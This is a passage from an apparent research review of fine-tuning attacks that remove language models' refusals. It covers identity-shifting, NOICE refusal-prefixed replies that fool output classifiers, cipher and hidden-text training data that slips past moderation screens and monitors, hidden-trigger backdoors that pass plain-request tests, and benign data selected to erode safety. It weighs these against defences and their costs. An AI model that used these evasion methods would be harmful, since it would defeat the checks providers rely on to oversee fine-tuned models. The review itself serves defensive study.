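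Identity-shifting lowers the probability that the model refuses, P(R), while NOICE raises the probability that it gives a harmful reply after starting with a refusal, P(H | R). The researchers checked this on Llama-3-8B-Instruct by forcing replies to begin with each kind of opening and counting the harmful ones.

| Version of the model | Opens with a refusal | Harmful after a refusal | Harmful without a refusal | Harmful overall |
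|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90.7% | 3.7% | 87% | 8.7% |
| After identity-shifting | 17.3% | 5% | 87.3% | 73% |
| After NOICE | 85.7% | 65% | 87.3% | 56% |

The figures in the column for replies without a refusal barely change. Even the original model gave a harmful answer 87% of the time once its reply had begun without a refusal, so neither attack had to supply any harmful knowledge. The formula gives 73% for identity-shifting, which matches the measured rate. For NOICE it gives about 68% against a measured 56%, probably because a model does not treat an imposed opening quite like one it wrote itself. Even so, the split describes the two mechanisms well enough to show why a defence against one can fail against the other. For example, NOICE still succeeded 48% of the time when the original model wrote the first 15 tokens.

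NOICE also worked on two commercial services. GPT-4o gave harmful replies to 8.6% of the test requests before fine-tuning and 57% afterwards. Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, which the researchers fine-tuned through Amazon's cloud, went from 1.3% to 72%. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 10.2% of the training data, compared with 9.8% of the ordinary dataset it was built from, and the data passed OpenAI's screen for fine-tuning jobs. OpenAI then made the finished model available, so its safety tests did not stop the model either.

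Llama Guard 3, a Meta classifier that reads the finished reply, cut the success rate of identity-shifting to 9–11% on the three open models but left that of NOICE at 31–47%. Kazdan and colleagues thought that NOICE's opening refusal caused the classifier to label the reply safe. This matters for live monitoring, which relies on the same kind of classifier.

On GPT-4o, by contrast, the team's identity-shifting attack produced a harmfulness rate of 1.3%, lower than the original model's 8.6%. OpenAI may have fixed the vulnerability that Qi and colleagues reported to it in 2023. But training on the unmodified ordinary data also lowered GPT-4o's rate, to 4.3%, and Kazdan and colleagues suspected that OpenAI applied stricter moderation to fine-tuned models in general. Either way, the 1.3% figure deserves some caution, because they also wrote that cost had kept them from testing other attacks on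 commercial models, which seems to conflict with a table that gives results for several.

The researchers reported NOICE to OpenAI in January 2025, and OpenAI paid them a bug bounty the next month. OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed that they understood the work and agreed to its publication. Their published statements do not mention a fix.

### Mixing safety examples into the customer's file

A provider can also mix safety examples, which pair harmful requests with refusals, into the customer's data so that training rewards the model for continuing to refuse such requests.

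In 2023, Qi and colleagues tested whether adding safety examples to the fine-tuning data would make GPT-3.5 Turbo less harmful. With three safety examples mixed into the ten identity-shifting ones, the harmfulness rate fell from 87.3% to 43.3%. Five brought it to 40.0% and ten to 13.0%. When the training data held 100 openly harmful examples, adding 100 safety examples cut the rate from 91.8% to 23.0%, and most of that drop came from the first 50. The model did not recover its original behaviour in any of these cases. The researchers found this unsurprising, since OpenAI had built the original refusals through a long programme of training on human feedback, and they did not expect a handful of example refusals to replace it.

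In the identity-shifting test, the provider's examples worked best when they made up half of the combined data. That is practical when the customer's file has ten lines. For a customer with 50,000 examples, the same proportion would require a lot of extra training and could pull the model away from the customer's task.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Fine-tuning based Jailbreak Attack with Backdoor Enhanced Safety Alignment*, made a small set of safety examples more effective by putting a secret string of 150 random tokens in front of each one. The model learns to connect the string with refusing harmful requests, much as an attacker's hidden trigger connects a code word with bad behaviour. After training, the provider silently adds the same string to every conversation. The original GPT-3.5 Turbo had an attack success rate of 5.5%, which rose to 75.6% after fine-tuning on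 100 openly harmful examples. Adding 11 ordinary safety examples to the training data lowered the rate only to 60.0%, while adding the same 11 with the secret string lowered it to 14.9%.

The method did even better against identity-shifting. The attack success rate fell from 89.5% to 0.4% for Llama-2-7B-Chat and from 48.7% to 4.7% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, slightly below each model's starting rate. These figures aren't comparable to the 13.0% from Qi and colleagues, because Wang and colleagues counted an attack as successful whenever the reply lacked certain refusal phrases, instead of using a judge's grade. This kind of keyword check can misclassify harmless answers as harmful. It would also score a NOICE reply as safe, because the reply begins with a refusal.

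The model's weights were still damaged after the repair. Llama-2-7B-Chat, trained on the openly harmful examples, answered 3.6% of harmful requests with the secret string and 26.2% without it. The defence therefore suits a closed service, where the provider adds the string to each conversation, and offers much less to a provider that releases the weights. It also depends on customers never learning the string.

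General ability also fell. On a set of school science questions, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 82.5% before the identity-shifting attack, 68.2% after it and 65.2% with the defence in place. Qi and colleagues had found that their fine-tuned models still performed well on ordinary tasks, so the size of this side effect probably depends on the data and the test.

A lower rate of harmful answers after adding safety examples can also mislead the provider. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100 refusals and 100 harmful examples, with a hidden trigger in each harmful example. The model then gave harmful answers to 4.2% of plain requests and 63.3% of requests with the trigger. It had learned from the refusals to behave well when the trigger was absent, so a post-training check with plain requests would have revealed little wrong. Constraining the first tokens, as the team did in 2024, worked better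 against hidden triggers and cut the rate on triggered requests from 90.9% to 10.9% for Llama-2-7B-Chat.

Both studies appeared before NOICE, so they leave open whether safety examples would work against it. The examples might work, because each one shows a refusal that ends the reply, and NOICE weakens the link between refusing and ending the reply.

### Evidence on models of 2025 and 2026

All the rates above for identity-shifting and NOICE come from models released in 2023 and 2024. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku are the most recent commercial ones, and their developers have since replaced both with much stronger models. The results show that several companies' models had the weakness, but they include no harmfulness rates for models released in 2025 or 2026.

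Older results may overstate or understate the risk to newer models. For their 2026 survey, Li and colleagues tested a range of fine-tuning attacks and defences under a single set-up. They found that an attack's effect depended heavily on the model and did not increase steadily with model size. Some attacks that edit a model's weights directly were much less effective on recent open models than on earlier ones. Defences built for one stage of fine-tuning rarely protected against attacks at another, so a provider can't assume that a safeguard tested against identity-shifting will work against other attacks.

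Safety training may also now affect more of a reply than its first words. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares a staged training method with a standard one on three models. The researchers measured how strongly each method reduced the probability of each token in an unsafe reply. Over tokens 20 to 100, the average score was 3.3 for the standard method and 9.0 for the staged one. The staged models were also safer when someone supplied the opening of a harmful answer. If the first-words explanation is right, such a model should lose less of its safety when fine-tuning changes how its replies begin.

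Qi and colleagues partly tested that expectation in 2024 by training Llama-2-7B-Chat to recover and refuse even after a harmful opening to its answer. Attacks that supplied 40 tokens of a harmful answer then succeeded 4.5% of the time, down from 57.0%, and the model also lost less of its safety when fine-tuned on ordinary data. Fine-tuning on harmful data still broke its refusals, though in several cases less completely than before.

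## Harmful training data hidden in ciphers and other encodings

Unlike identity-shifting and NOICE files, encoded data contains harmful text, but in a form that a classifier cannot interpret. Halawi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Covert Malicious Finetuning*, used such data to train GPT-4 through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. OpenAI had given them early access as part of its outside testing programme. They warned OpenAI more than 90 days before they published. At that time, OpenAI let only trusted commercial partners fine-tune GPT-4, so an ordinary customer could not have copied the attack.

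The researchers first used harmless text to teach a model to read and write an encoding it did not know. They then trained it to comply with harmful requests, using requests and answers written in that encoding. Anyone who knows the encoding can afterwards send the model a coded request and decode the reply. The researchers tried a simple letter cipher, whose output looks like random letters, and a scheme that hides a message inside lines of English.

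### What the fine-tuned model answered

The test used 520 harmful instructions from AdvBench, a public collection. GPT-4 without the extra training classified each reply as a refusal, a harmful answer or unclear. The table shows the results for the letter cipher.

| Model and conversation | Harmful | Refusal | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-4, plain English | 0.6% | 99.4% | 0% |
| Fine-tuned GPT-4, plain English | 0% | 100% | 0% |
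| Fine-tuned GPT-4, encoded, judged after decoding | 99.4% | 0.6% | 0% |
| Fine-tuned GPT-4, encoded, judged without decoding | 4.2% | 4.6% | 91.1% |
| Original GPT-4, encoded | 3.8% | 1.2% | 95.0% |

The fine-tuned model gave harmful answers to 517 of the 520 encoded requests and refused all 520 in plain English. The original GPT-4 had answered about three of the plain-English requests, so the fine-tuned model would have scored slightly better on a plain-English safety test. The hidden-text scheme worked nearly as well, with 95.1% of its decoded replies judged harmful. Halawi and colleagues compared these rates with published results for two earlier attacks that made GPT-4 produce harmful replies in readable English, one using prompts (53.8%) and one using fine-tuning (80.8%).

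Teaching GPT-4 the cipher weakened its refusals even before any harmful training. At that stage, the model gave harmful answers to 25.8% of encoded requests and 1.7% of plain ones. Its safety training seems to have only partly carried over to encoded text. A provider that taught a model an unusual notation for legitimate reasons might see a similar effect, although the experiment covered only this cipher.

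The 99.4% figure measures how often the model complied, not how useful its answers were. Several of the decoded replies in the paper's random sample are vague. When asked for a program that could break into a secure network, the model described hacking in general terms and wrote no program. When asked to create a website, it claimed to have created one and described the contents. An expert would probably learn little from either reply.

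### What the model lost by working in code

Halawi and colleagues measured the model's ability by encoding the 1,172 multiple-choice questions of ARC-Challenge, a test of common-sense knowledge. GPT-4 answered 80.5% correctly after it had learned the cipher, and slightly fewer after the harmful training. This was worse than it did in plain English and a little worse than GPT-3.5 Turbo, but better than Llama 2 70B, a leading open model of the time. The model scored higher with the hidden-text scheme, at 84.3%, probably because it was still working with English words. When the researchers cut the cipher lessons to a tenth, the score fell from 80.5% to 67.2%, so an attacker who wanted a small training file would have to accept a weaker model.

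In 2025, Davies and colleagues trained GPT-4o with both encodings and measured the loss of safety in a way more relevant to misuse, by scoring whether its answers to harmful multiple-choice questions were correct. With the letter cipher, the model got 62.3% right on questions about improvised explosives and 100% on questions about copyright violation. With hidden text, it got 90.2% on explosives and 94.9% on copyright. The exact figures are uncertain because there were only 61 explosives questions and 39 copyright questions, and the researchers warned that the explosives set may contain wrong answers. But the hidden-text model answered the explosives questions even though its harmful training data covered only copyright.

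Halawi and colleagues argued that the attack mattered because GPT-4, though weakened by it, still outperformed the open models that anyone could train without checks. That comparison dates from the time of Llama 2, and open models have improved a great deal since. An attacker now gains from this method only if a closed model, despite performing worse in encoded text, still outperforms the best open one.

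### Which models can learn a code

GPT-3.5 Turbo could not learn the cipher. After the same training, it scored close to chance on the encoded ARC questions. In *TrojanPraise*, Xie, Song and Luo (2026) found the same problem when they repeated the attack on three open models, Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They sent each model 50 encoded requests, and few of the decoded replies made sense. They concluded that less capable models are less vulnerable because they cannot learn the encoding well enough.

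Somewhat larger models can learn encodings. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, trained Qwen2.5-14B and Gemma-4-31B on four encodings, and both models then gave harmful answers to encoded requests at high rates. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen model succeeded where its 7-billion-parameter relative had failed, which suggests that size matters. But the two teams trained their models differently, so poor training could also explain the smaller model's failure. Youstra and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks*, noted that their own fine-tuning needed careful adjustment. They also found that the gap between a model's ability in plain text and in encoded text narrowed as models grew, so they chose Llama 3.1 70B for their experiments.

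Youstra and colleagues also tried two more secure ciphers, but even that model could not produce harmful answers in either after fine-tuning, so they dropped both from their tests. An attacker therefore needs an encoding that is easy enough for the model to learn and obscure enough for the provider to miss. The letter cipher is weak by cryptographic standards. Halawi and colleagues estimated that about 100 characters of encoded text are enough to break it, although this was hard for the language models of the time. Li and colleagues also listed as drawbacks the cost of teaching the cipher and the limited range of what a model can express in it, and they expected providers to become quicker at identifying such attacks.

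Youstra and colleagues expected future models to learn harder ciphers, which would help attackers. But stronger models also make better monitors. The attack depends on the fine-tuned model being able to decode text that the provider's checks can't.

### Why the screen of the file missed it

Halawi and colleagues first submitted their harmful data without encoding. OpenAI's screen flagged 99% of it and rejected the job, but the encoded version passed.

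Later tests of the public moderation tool gave the same result. Youstra and colleagues ran it on harmful prompts in seven encodings, and it caught none of them in six encodings and 0.2% in the seventh. A stricter threshold would hardly have helped, because the encoded text has no readable content for such a classifier to score.

Halawi and colleagues also wrote that OpenAI rejected a file if its screen flagged even one row, which agrees with the account by Li, Wang and Li. But the file that Halawi's group saw rejected was almost entirely harmful, so their experiment does not show whether OpenAI tolerated a few flags.

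Hidden text is easier to catch in one respect, because it consists of real words. When Davies and colleagues tried to train GPT-4o on explosives questions with the hidden-text scheme, OpenAI's screen flagged the data. They suspected that the cause was explosives-related words appearing without context. They trained on the copyright questions alone, and those passed. A screen that relies on such words could miss harmful advice on other subjects, much of which uses ordinary vocabulary.

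### Why the test of the finished model missed it

The fine-tuned GPT-4 behaved well in plain English partly because the researchers had included refusals in its training data. A version trained without them gave harmful answers to 7.7% of the plain-English requests, compared with 0.6% for the original model, and a provider that compared the two might have noticed. The version trained with refusals refused harmful requests in plain English but complied with encoded ones. Similarly, the GPT-3.5 Turbo that Qi and colleagues trained on refusals mostly behaved well until a request contained its hidden trigger.

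If the provider had sent 5,200 plain requests instead of 520, it would have measured the model's behavior in plain English more precisely but learned nothing about its behavior in the cipher. Hu and colleagues saw the same pattern in newer models, where harmful answers to plain requests stayed near zero for every combination of model and encoding except Qwen2.5-14B with hidden text. Egler and colleagues trained OpenAI models on both of the 2024 encodings, and these models also passed the company's checks.

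A useful test would have to put its requests in the same code. The provider is well placed to do that, because a tester can learn the encoding from the same training file that teaches it to the model. In 2024, the difficulty was finding a tester that could learn it. Halawi and colleagues found that GPT-4 could not decode either of their encodings after seeing 25 examples of each. Davies and colleagues report that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from October 2024, decoded both, and Egler and colleagues later built an auditing agent that can work out a cipher and use it to question the model.

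### Why a filter on live traffic missed it

To imitate a filter on live conversations, the researchers gave GPT-4 the encoded replies without decoding them. It labelled 4.2% of the letter-cipher replies as harmful, and 9% of the hidden-text replies, where some telltale words remained visible. Much of the 4.2% may be noise, because the same check labelled 3.8% of replies from the original GPT-4 as harmful, and that model had no training in the cipher and mostly produced confused replies.

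The code evaded the filter because it was unfamiliar. Fine-tuning lets an attacker teach the model a code that the filter cannot decode. When Halawi and colleagues instead rewrote the same harmful replies in two common encodings that GPT-4 could already decode, it labelled 99.2% and 99.4% of them as harmful, the same rate as for plain English. Those encodings are also poor tools for an attacker, because the original GPT-4 gave harmful answers to only 1.5% of requests in one and 34.0% in the other.

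The experiment used GPT-4 in place of OpenAI's real monitoring, but it shows that a capable general model could not recognise the harm. OpenAI might still notice an ordinary customer whose traffic consisted of nonsense, perhaps by some means other than a classifier.

### Using the model that knows the code

A provider can ask the fine-tuned model itself to check for encoded harmful content, since that model understands the encoding. When Halawi and colleagues asked their fine-tuned GPT-4 to judge its own encoded replies, it labelled 99.2% of them as harmful, close to the result for the decoded text. They noted, however, that an attacker could add training examples that teach the model to refuse questions about whether its replies are harmful, or to answer them falsely. A provider that relied on the model's answers might then trust a file more than if it had not asked.

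Hu and colleagues found a way to use the model's knowledge without asking for its opinion. They start with a model that has learned the encoding from harmless text and keep its weights θ fixed. They then search for a standing instruction s, written in ordinary language, that makes the suspicious replies as probable as possible:

$$\min_{s}\ \sum_{i=1}^{m} -\log p(a_i \mid s, u_i;\ \theta)$$

The method searches for an instruction that makes the encoded replies more likely. Fine-tuning has the same objective but changes the model's weights instead. If the replies teach a model to help with crime, an instruction to help with crime should make them more likely, and a person can read that instruction. Searching directly over sentences is difficult, so the method first trains a block of numbers to stand in for the instruction. It then has the model put those numbers into words and keeps the wording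 that best fits the data.

The researchers ran the search four times for each of the eight combinations of model and encoding. In every combination, at least one run produced an instruction that mentioned harmful subjects or openly told the model to do harm. The same search on a model that had not learned the encoding produced bland instructions in all but one case, which suggests that the signal came from the decoded meaning. For Gemma, many of the recovered texts were statements about refusing harmful requests. Hu and colleagues thought the model's safety training had affected how it put the numbers into words, but a reviewer would still see that the texts concerned harmful requests.

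One success in four runs is a lenient standard, and the researchers did not try the search on encoded or unusual files from honest customers, so its false positive rate on such files is unknown. A provider would also have to separate the harmless lessons from the suspicious examples first, as the researchers did when they built the experiment.

### Strange text as a warning sign

Davies and colleagues wrote that the 2024 attacks "fail simple detection defences", because a monitor can flag a conversation as odd without decoding it. They noted that GPT-4 had marked 91.1% of the encoded replies as unclear. GPT-4 labelled only 4.6% as refusals, so a provider that blocked every reply labelled harmful or unclear would have stopped 95.3% of them.

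The "unclear" label is weaker evidence of a strange reply than it sounds, because the judge was told to use it for any reply that neither refused nor gave a harmful answer on the subject. Halawi and colleagues give the example of a reply that explains how to make a bath bomb when someone has asked how to make a bomb, which is clear to a reader. A helpful answer to an ordinary question would also get this label. GPT-4 marked 95.0% of the original model's replies to encoded requests as unclear too, and nobody had trained that model to do anything harmful.

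Davies and colleagues built a monitor to spot unusual conversations, and in their tests on GPT-4o it stopped roughly two thirds to three quarters of the encoded exchanges. They expected a stricter version to stop more. The argument that encoded data attracts attention therefore holds for the letter cipher, since thousands of lines of apparent gibberish give the provider a reason to investigate.

Hidden text is harder to block than a cipher. Halawi and colleagues pointed out that a rule allowing only English text would stop the letter cipher but not the hidden-text scheme, and that an attacker could develop subtler ways of hiding a message. *Invisible Safety Threat*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, reports that GPT-4.1 and three open models learned to conceal harmful answers inside ordinary-looking ones, all of which a safety classifier labelled safe.

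### The cost of rejecting what is unclear

One way to put a number on strangeness is to ask how improbable a text is according to the original model. For a reply of n tokens, the average surprise is

$$S(a) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(a_t \mid a_{<t}, s, u;\ \theta)$$

where a_{<t} stands for the tokens that come before token t. Ordinary prose scores low, since each word helps the model predict the next. Suppose that a model has to guess a text letter by letter and has no idea what comes next. If all 26 letters are equally likely, the average surprise is log 26, or about 3.3. A protein sequence uses 20 letters, one for each standard amino acid, and the same calculation gives about 3.0. Real scores would differ, because neither kind of text is truly random, but a limit low enough to catch the cipher could easily catch the protein as well.

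Youstra and colleagues name protein engineering as a field that has benefited from fine-tuning, and both they and Egler and colleagues include protein datasets among their harmless test jobs. Egler and colleagues also include a Kashmiri dataset, because languages with little training data are a hard case for a detector. Another of their datasets contains deliberately insecure programs written for teaching, which a monitor may interpret correctly and still classify as suspicious. A company with its own programming language, like the one thomas11 was trying to teach, could have the same problem.

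These mistakes would fall repeatedly on the same few customers. A monitor that cannot interpret Kashmiri will flag nearly every conversation in a Kashmiri assistant as unclear, so a rule that blocks unclear conversations would make the product useless. The false positive rate across all customers might still look small. Suppose a provider receives 10,000 jobs, of which 20 use ciphers and 100 contain honest text that its monitor cannot interpret. Rejecting everything unclear would stop the 20 attacks, but 100 of the 120 rejected jobs would be honest.

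The same numbers look better if the provider reviews the unclear jobs before deciding. It would have 120 files to examine, and a biologist or a Kashmiri speaker could clear many of them quickly. Customers could also explain what their data is for, although an attacker could lie. Review takes time and may expose confidential data to more people, which some businesses would not accept.

A better monitor would leave fewer files unclear. Youstra and colleagues told a Claude model to reject encrypted messages and tested it on prompts from several jobs, including their protein jobs. It classified more than 99% of the protein prompts correctly, so the instruction did not make it mistake proteins for ciphers. Its lowest accuracy on a harmless job was 83%, on a collection of general chat. That figure also counts missed harmful prompts in plain English as errors, so the false positive rate cannot be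 calculated from it. Youstra and colleagues did not test the monitor on a rare language.

Halawi and colleagues suggested a different compromise, in which a provider whose strongest models are far ahead of open ones lets only trusted partners fine-tune them and monitors what those partners do. This would have kept the public from using their attack, as OpenAI's restrictions on GPT-4 did at the time. It would also shut out small firms and researchers who have no relationship with the provider, including many who work on rare languages.

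## Ordinary training data that weakens refusals

Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's refusals when nobody intends it to. In their 2023 study, Qi and colleagues trained models on public datasets that developers commonly use to teach models to follow instructions, and the rate of harmful answers rose in every case.

### Three public datasets

Alpaca is a Stanford collection of about 52,000 instructions with replies, and Dolly is a similar collection from the software company Databricks. LLaVA-Instruct contains conversations about images, so the researchers used it only with Llama-2-7B-Chat, after adding a component that processes images. They trained each model for one pass through the data, using the officially recommended settings for Llama-2. The table gives the share of their 330 harmful requests whose replies received the worst grade.

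| Model | Dataset | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

The starting rates differ because each dataset has its own standing instruction, which the researchers also used in the tests. These increases are much smaller than those from ten identity-shifting examples, but they affect users who have done nothing wrong. Qi and colleagues imagine a company that fine-tunes a chatbot for high school students, relies on the original model's refusals and takes no precautions of its own.

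Fine-tuning also consistently weakened refusals more for requests about malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning than for other kinds, in both models and with every dataset. The researchers thought that the original safety training might have covered these subjects less well, or that the models' pre-training text might explain the difference. A provider's test has to include these subjects, and Microsoft's documented categories leave out fraud.

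More recent evidence is mixed. In the *RefusalGuard* experiments, training on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, substantially weakened the refusals of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, though less than harmful data did. In their 2026 survey, Li and colleagues trained two small models on 5,000 Alpaca examples and found no substantial loss. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct refused 95% of 100 harmful requests afterwards, up from 82%, and Qwen3-4B-Instruct refused 99%, down from 100%. Their run was shorter than a full pass through Alpaca, which may account for part of the difference. A customer therefore can't assume from a file's harmlessness alone whether training on it will weaken the model's refusals.

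### Which harmless examples do the most damage

Qi and colleagues warned that attackers might search for the harmless data that weakens a model most. In *What is in Your Safe Data?*, He, Xia and Henderson carried out that search. They used keywords to remove malicious requests, explicitly harmful information and refusals from Alpaca and Dolly, then ranked the remaining data by two measures of similarity to a small set of openly harmful examples.

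One measure uses the model's internal representation of a text, the list of numbers that the model computes as it reads. Texts that the model processes in similar ways get similar lists. The researchers took the numbers at the end of each reply and compared them with those for the harmful examples. They expected examples close to the harmful ones to change the weights in similar ways during training.

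The other measure compares the pushes themselves. An example's gradient gives the direction in which training on it would move the weights. Suppose the provider trains for one small step of size η on a harmless example x. For a harmful request and answer z that is not in the file, the change in the training objective is approximately

$$\ell_z(\theta') - \ell_z(\theta) \approx -\eta\,\nabla\ell_z(\theta)\cdot\nabla\ell_x(\theta)$$

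where θ and θ′ are the weights before and after the step. If the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, their product is positive and the objective for z falls. The harmful answer has become a little more probable, although the model has never trained on it. If they point in opposite directions, training on x makes the harmful answer less probable. The approximation holds only for a small step from the starting weights, so it says less about the later stages of training.

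Similarity to harmful answers, by itself, predicted poorly which examples would weaken refusals. When the researchers ranked Alpaca by that similarity alone, the 100 lowest-ranked examples did about as much damage as the 100 highest. The ranking became useful once they also measured each example's similarity to refusals of the same harmful requests and subtracted it from the score. Examples then ranked high if they pushed the model towards answering and away from refusing.

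They then trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on different selections and sent each model 520 harmful requests. GPT-3.5 graded the replies, and the table gives the share with the worst grade, averaged over five runs.

| Training data | Alpaca | Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| 100 random examples | 13.0% | 8.2% |
| 100 most similar by representation | 71.0% | 31.8% |
| 100 most similar by gradient | 66.5% | 53.3% |
| 100 ranked lowest by gradient | 3.8% | 17.5% |
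| Whole dataset | 34.6% | 44.8% |

The original model scored 0%, and 100 openly harmful examples raised that to 65.8%. The highest-ranked Alpaca examples were about as damaging as these openly harmful ones, which any moderation classifier should reject. On Dolly, the results of gradient selection varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 17.4 points, and the lowest-ranked examples did more damage than random ones. So the ranking was more useful for finding dangerous examples than safe ones.

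The selected examples included many lists, bullet points and mathematics questions. In one gradient selection from Alpaca, 45 of the 100 examples asked for a list, and about half of the top Dolly answers began as one. To test whether the format mattered, the researchers chose examples by format alone. Fine-tuning on 100 random list examples from Alpaca produced a harmful-answer rate of 39.4%, and 100 mathematics examples produced 56.3%. The researchers also rewrote the replies in the ordinary random selection as lists, which raised the rate from 13.0% to 55.5%. Since the questions were the same, the list format must have caused most of that increase.

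This fits the explanation that refusals depend on the first few words of a reply. He, Xia and Henderson conjectured that a model trained to open with the first item of a list moves away from opening with an apology. They also measured how similar the gradients of different examples were to those of harmful ones. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average similarity was 0.05 for list examples, 0.01 for GSM8K problems and about −0.04 for random examples. These numbers are very small, but small changes in the same direction add up over a whole file.

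The selection also worked on other models. Llama-3-8B's rate was 57.0% after fine-tuning on examples chosen with Llama-2-7B-Chat and 25.9% after fine-tuning on random examples. For Gemma-7B, the rates were 49.3% and 34.2%. These are all open models, so the figures don't show how well the selection would work on a closed one.

### Outliers, preferences and sound

Ranking examples by comparing them with harmful ones requires a collection of harmful examples, and the ranking can change with the collection. In *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety*, Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025) avoided this by scoring each example by the size of its gradient, a standard way to find outliers such as mislabelled data. They reasoned that a safety-trained model already fits ordinary safe text well, so the harmless examples it fits worst might push it furthest from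 its safe behaviour.

The raw score mostly picked examples with extremely short answers. A model trained on those examples answered harmful requests, but in only a word or two, which would be little use to a wrongdoer. The researchers then corrected the score for length, and a model trained on the new selection gave longer and more detailed harmful answers.

Before fine-tuning, Llama-2-7B-Chat's responses to Qi and colleagues' requests had an average harmfulness grade of 1.18 on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 1.13 after training on 100 random Alpaca examples and 1.38 after training on all of Alpaca. Training on the 100 outliers raised it to 3.47, close to the 3.55 reached with openly harmful data. On Dolly, the outliers gave 3.71 and random examples 1.21. The outliers weakened safety about as much as examples chosen by the earlier method, which compares candidates with harmful examples.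 The effect also appeared in six other open models, including Llama-2-70B-Chat.

Training on the Alpaca outliers also lowered the model's score on a general conversation test from 5.40 to 3.85. Random examples lowered it further, to 3.61, so the customer would see nothing unusual about the selected data. When the researchers hid a small share of outliers in a larger ordinary file, the model still became more harmful than one trained on random examples alone.

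Researchers have since found the same weakness with other kinds of training and data. *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs* (Yoon, Jeung and colleagues, 2026) reports that training on a small set of harmless preference data, which records which of two replies a customer prefers, led four OpenAI models to answer between 55% and 82% of harmful requests. Li and colleagues found that fine-tuning on a handful of harmless questions and answers cut the refusal rates of two small models from 74% to 6% and from 100% to 22%. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on selected harmless recordings raised the rate of harmful answers from single digits to as much as 87% in models that take speech as input.

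### Why a content filter finds nothing

Guan and colleagues ran their selected examples through Perspective and OpenAI's moderation tool, and both flagged far fewer of them than of a standard harmful dataset. The tools were right, because examples such as a list of birthday party ideas are harmless.

A moderation classifier scores only the text, but the damage from fine-tuning depends on both the text and the model. The clearest evidence comes from He, Xia and Henderson's rewritten replies, where a change of layout roughly quadrupled the rate of harmful answers without adding anything a classifier should object to. Fine-tuning on Alpaca made Llama-2-7B-Chat less safe in Qi and colleagues' experiment, but Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct refused more than before in Li and colleagues' test, so no label based on the text alone could be correct for both models.

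Lowering the classifier's threshold wouldn't help either. A stricter filter removes the examples that look closest to harmful, such as a customer's insults in a support chat, and nothing in the experiments suggests that those do the most damage. A provider could instead write a rule against the features that damaging examples share, but the rule would reject recipes, packing lists and homework help. The provider would also have to keep changing the rule, because the studies differ on what those features are. He, Xia and Henderson identified lists and mathematics, while Guan and colleagues' raw score picked out very short answers. In a 2026 study of the same two datasets, researchers found that open-ended questions with long answers did more damage.

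*DataShield* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) also measured two directions in the internal states of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. One separates harmful requests from harmless ones, and the other separates replies that comply from replies that refuse. After harmless fine-tuning, the model's internal state on harmful requests moved a long way towards compliance but only slightly along the harmfulness direction. Harmful and harmless requests remained clearly separable in its internal states, but the model had become readier to answer both. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) similarly argues that harmless fine-tuning disrupts the mechanism that steers harmful requests to a refusal. If so, refusals would be easy to lose but also fairly easy to restore, because the model can still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

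### The same rankings as a filter

If these rankings can identify the examples that weaken a model most, a provider can remove them before training. He, Xia and Henderson proposed this, and their GSM8K results illustrate it at a small scale. Training Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 random GSM8K problems raised its harmful-answer rate from 0% to 41.0%. The rate rose to 53.4% with the 100 highest-ranked problems and 19.4% with the 100 lowest-ranked.

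Whether the safer data is as useful to the customer is less certain. The model solved 18.4% of 500 test problems before fine-tuning, 21.0% after training on the random selection and 19.2% after training on the safer, lowest-ranked one. Those are gains of about 13 problems and about four. The researchers described the scores as similar, and the differences are no larger than the usual variation between runs, but the experiment is too small to show whether the safer selection taught the model as much.

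Later methods differ mainly in the signal they use. *Safety-Aware Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Choi, Du and Li, 2024) addresses a simpler problem, a file that mixes ordinary examples with openly harmful ones that nobody has labelled. The method finds the direction along which the examples' internal representations vary most and removes examples far from the centre, where harmful ones tended to collect. It doesn't need to judge wording, but it relies on the harmful examples forming a distinct group, and a file made up entirely of harmless examples contains no such group.

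*Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (2025) and DataShield take on that harder case and try to find the damaging examples in a harmless dataset. DataShield's starting point is a direction for compliance, computed from N harmful requests, each paired with a reply that complies and a reply that refuses:

$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r(u_i, a_i^{\text{comply}}) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r(u_i, a_i^{\text{refuse}})$$

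Here r is the model's internal state at one layer (a stage in its processing), averaged over the words of a reply. DataShield chooses the layer where the two kinds of reply are easiest to separate. It then scores each example in the customer's file by how far it shifts the model along v and removes the highest-scoring ones. On Alpaca and Dolly, with three open models, Zhang and colleagues found that training on high-scoring examples significantly degraded safety, while training on low-scoring ones preserved it.

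Representations take less compute than gradients, but they can rank examples wrongly. On GSM8K, He, Xia and Henderson's representation ranking was backwards. Fine-tuning on the 100 problems ranked most dangerous led to a harmful-answer rate of 18.3%, compared with 47.3% for the 100 ranked safest. The researchers pointed out that a representation reflects how the model reads an example, which may not match how training on that example changes the model. DataShield's measure works differently and may avoid this problem, though its published tests cover Alpaca and Dolly, the datasets used in most of this work.

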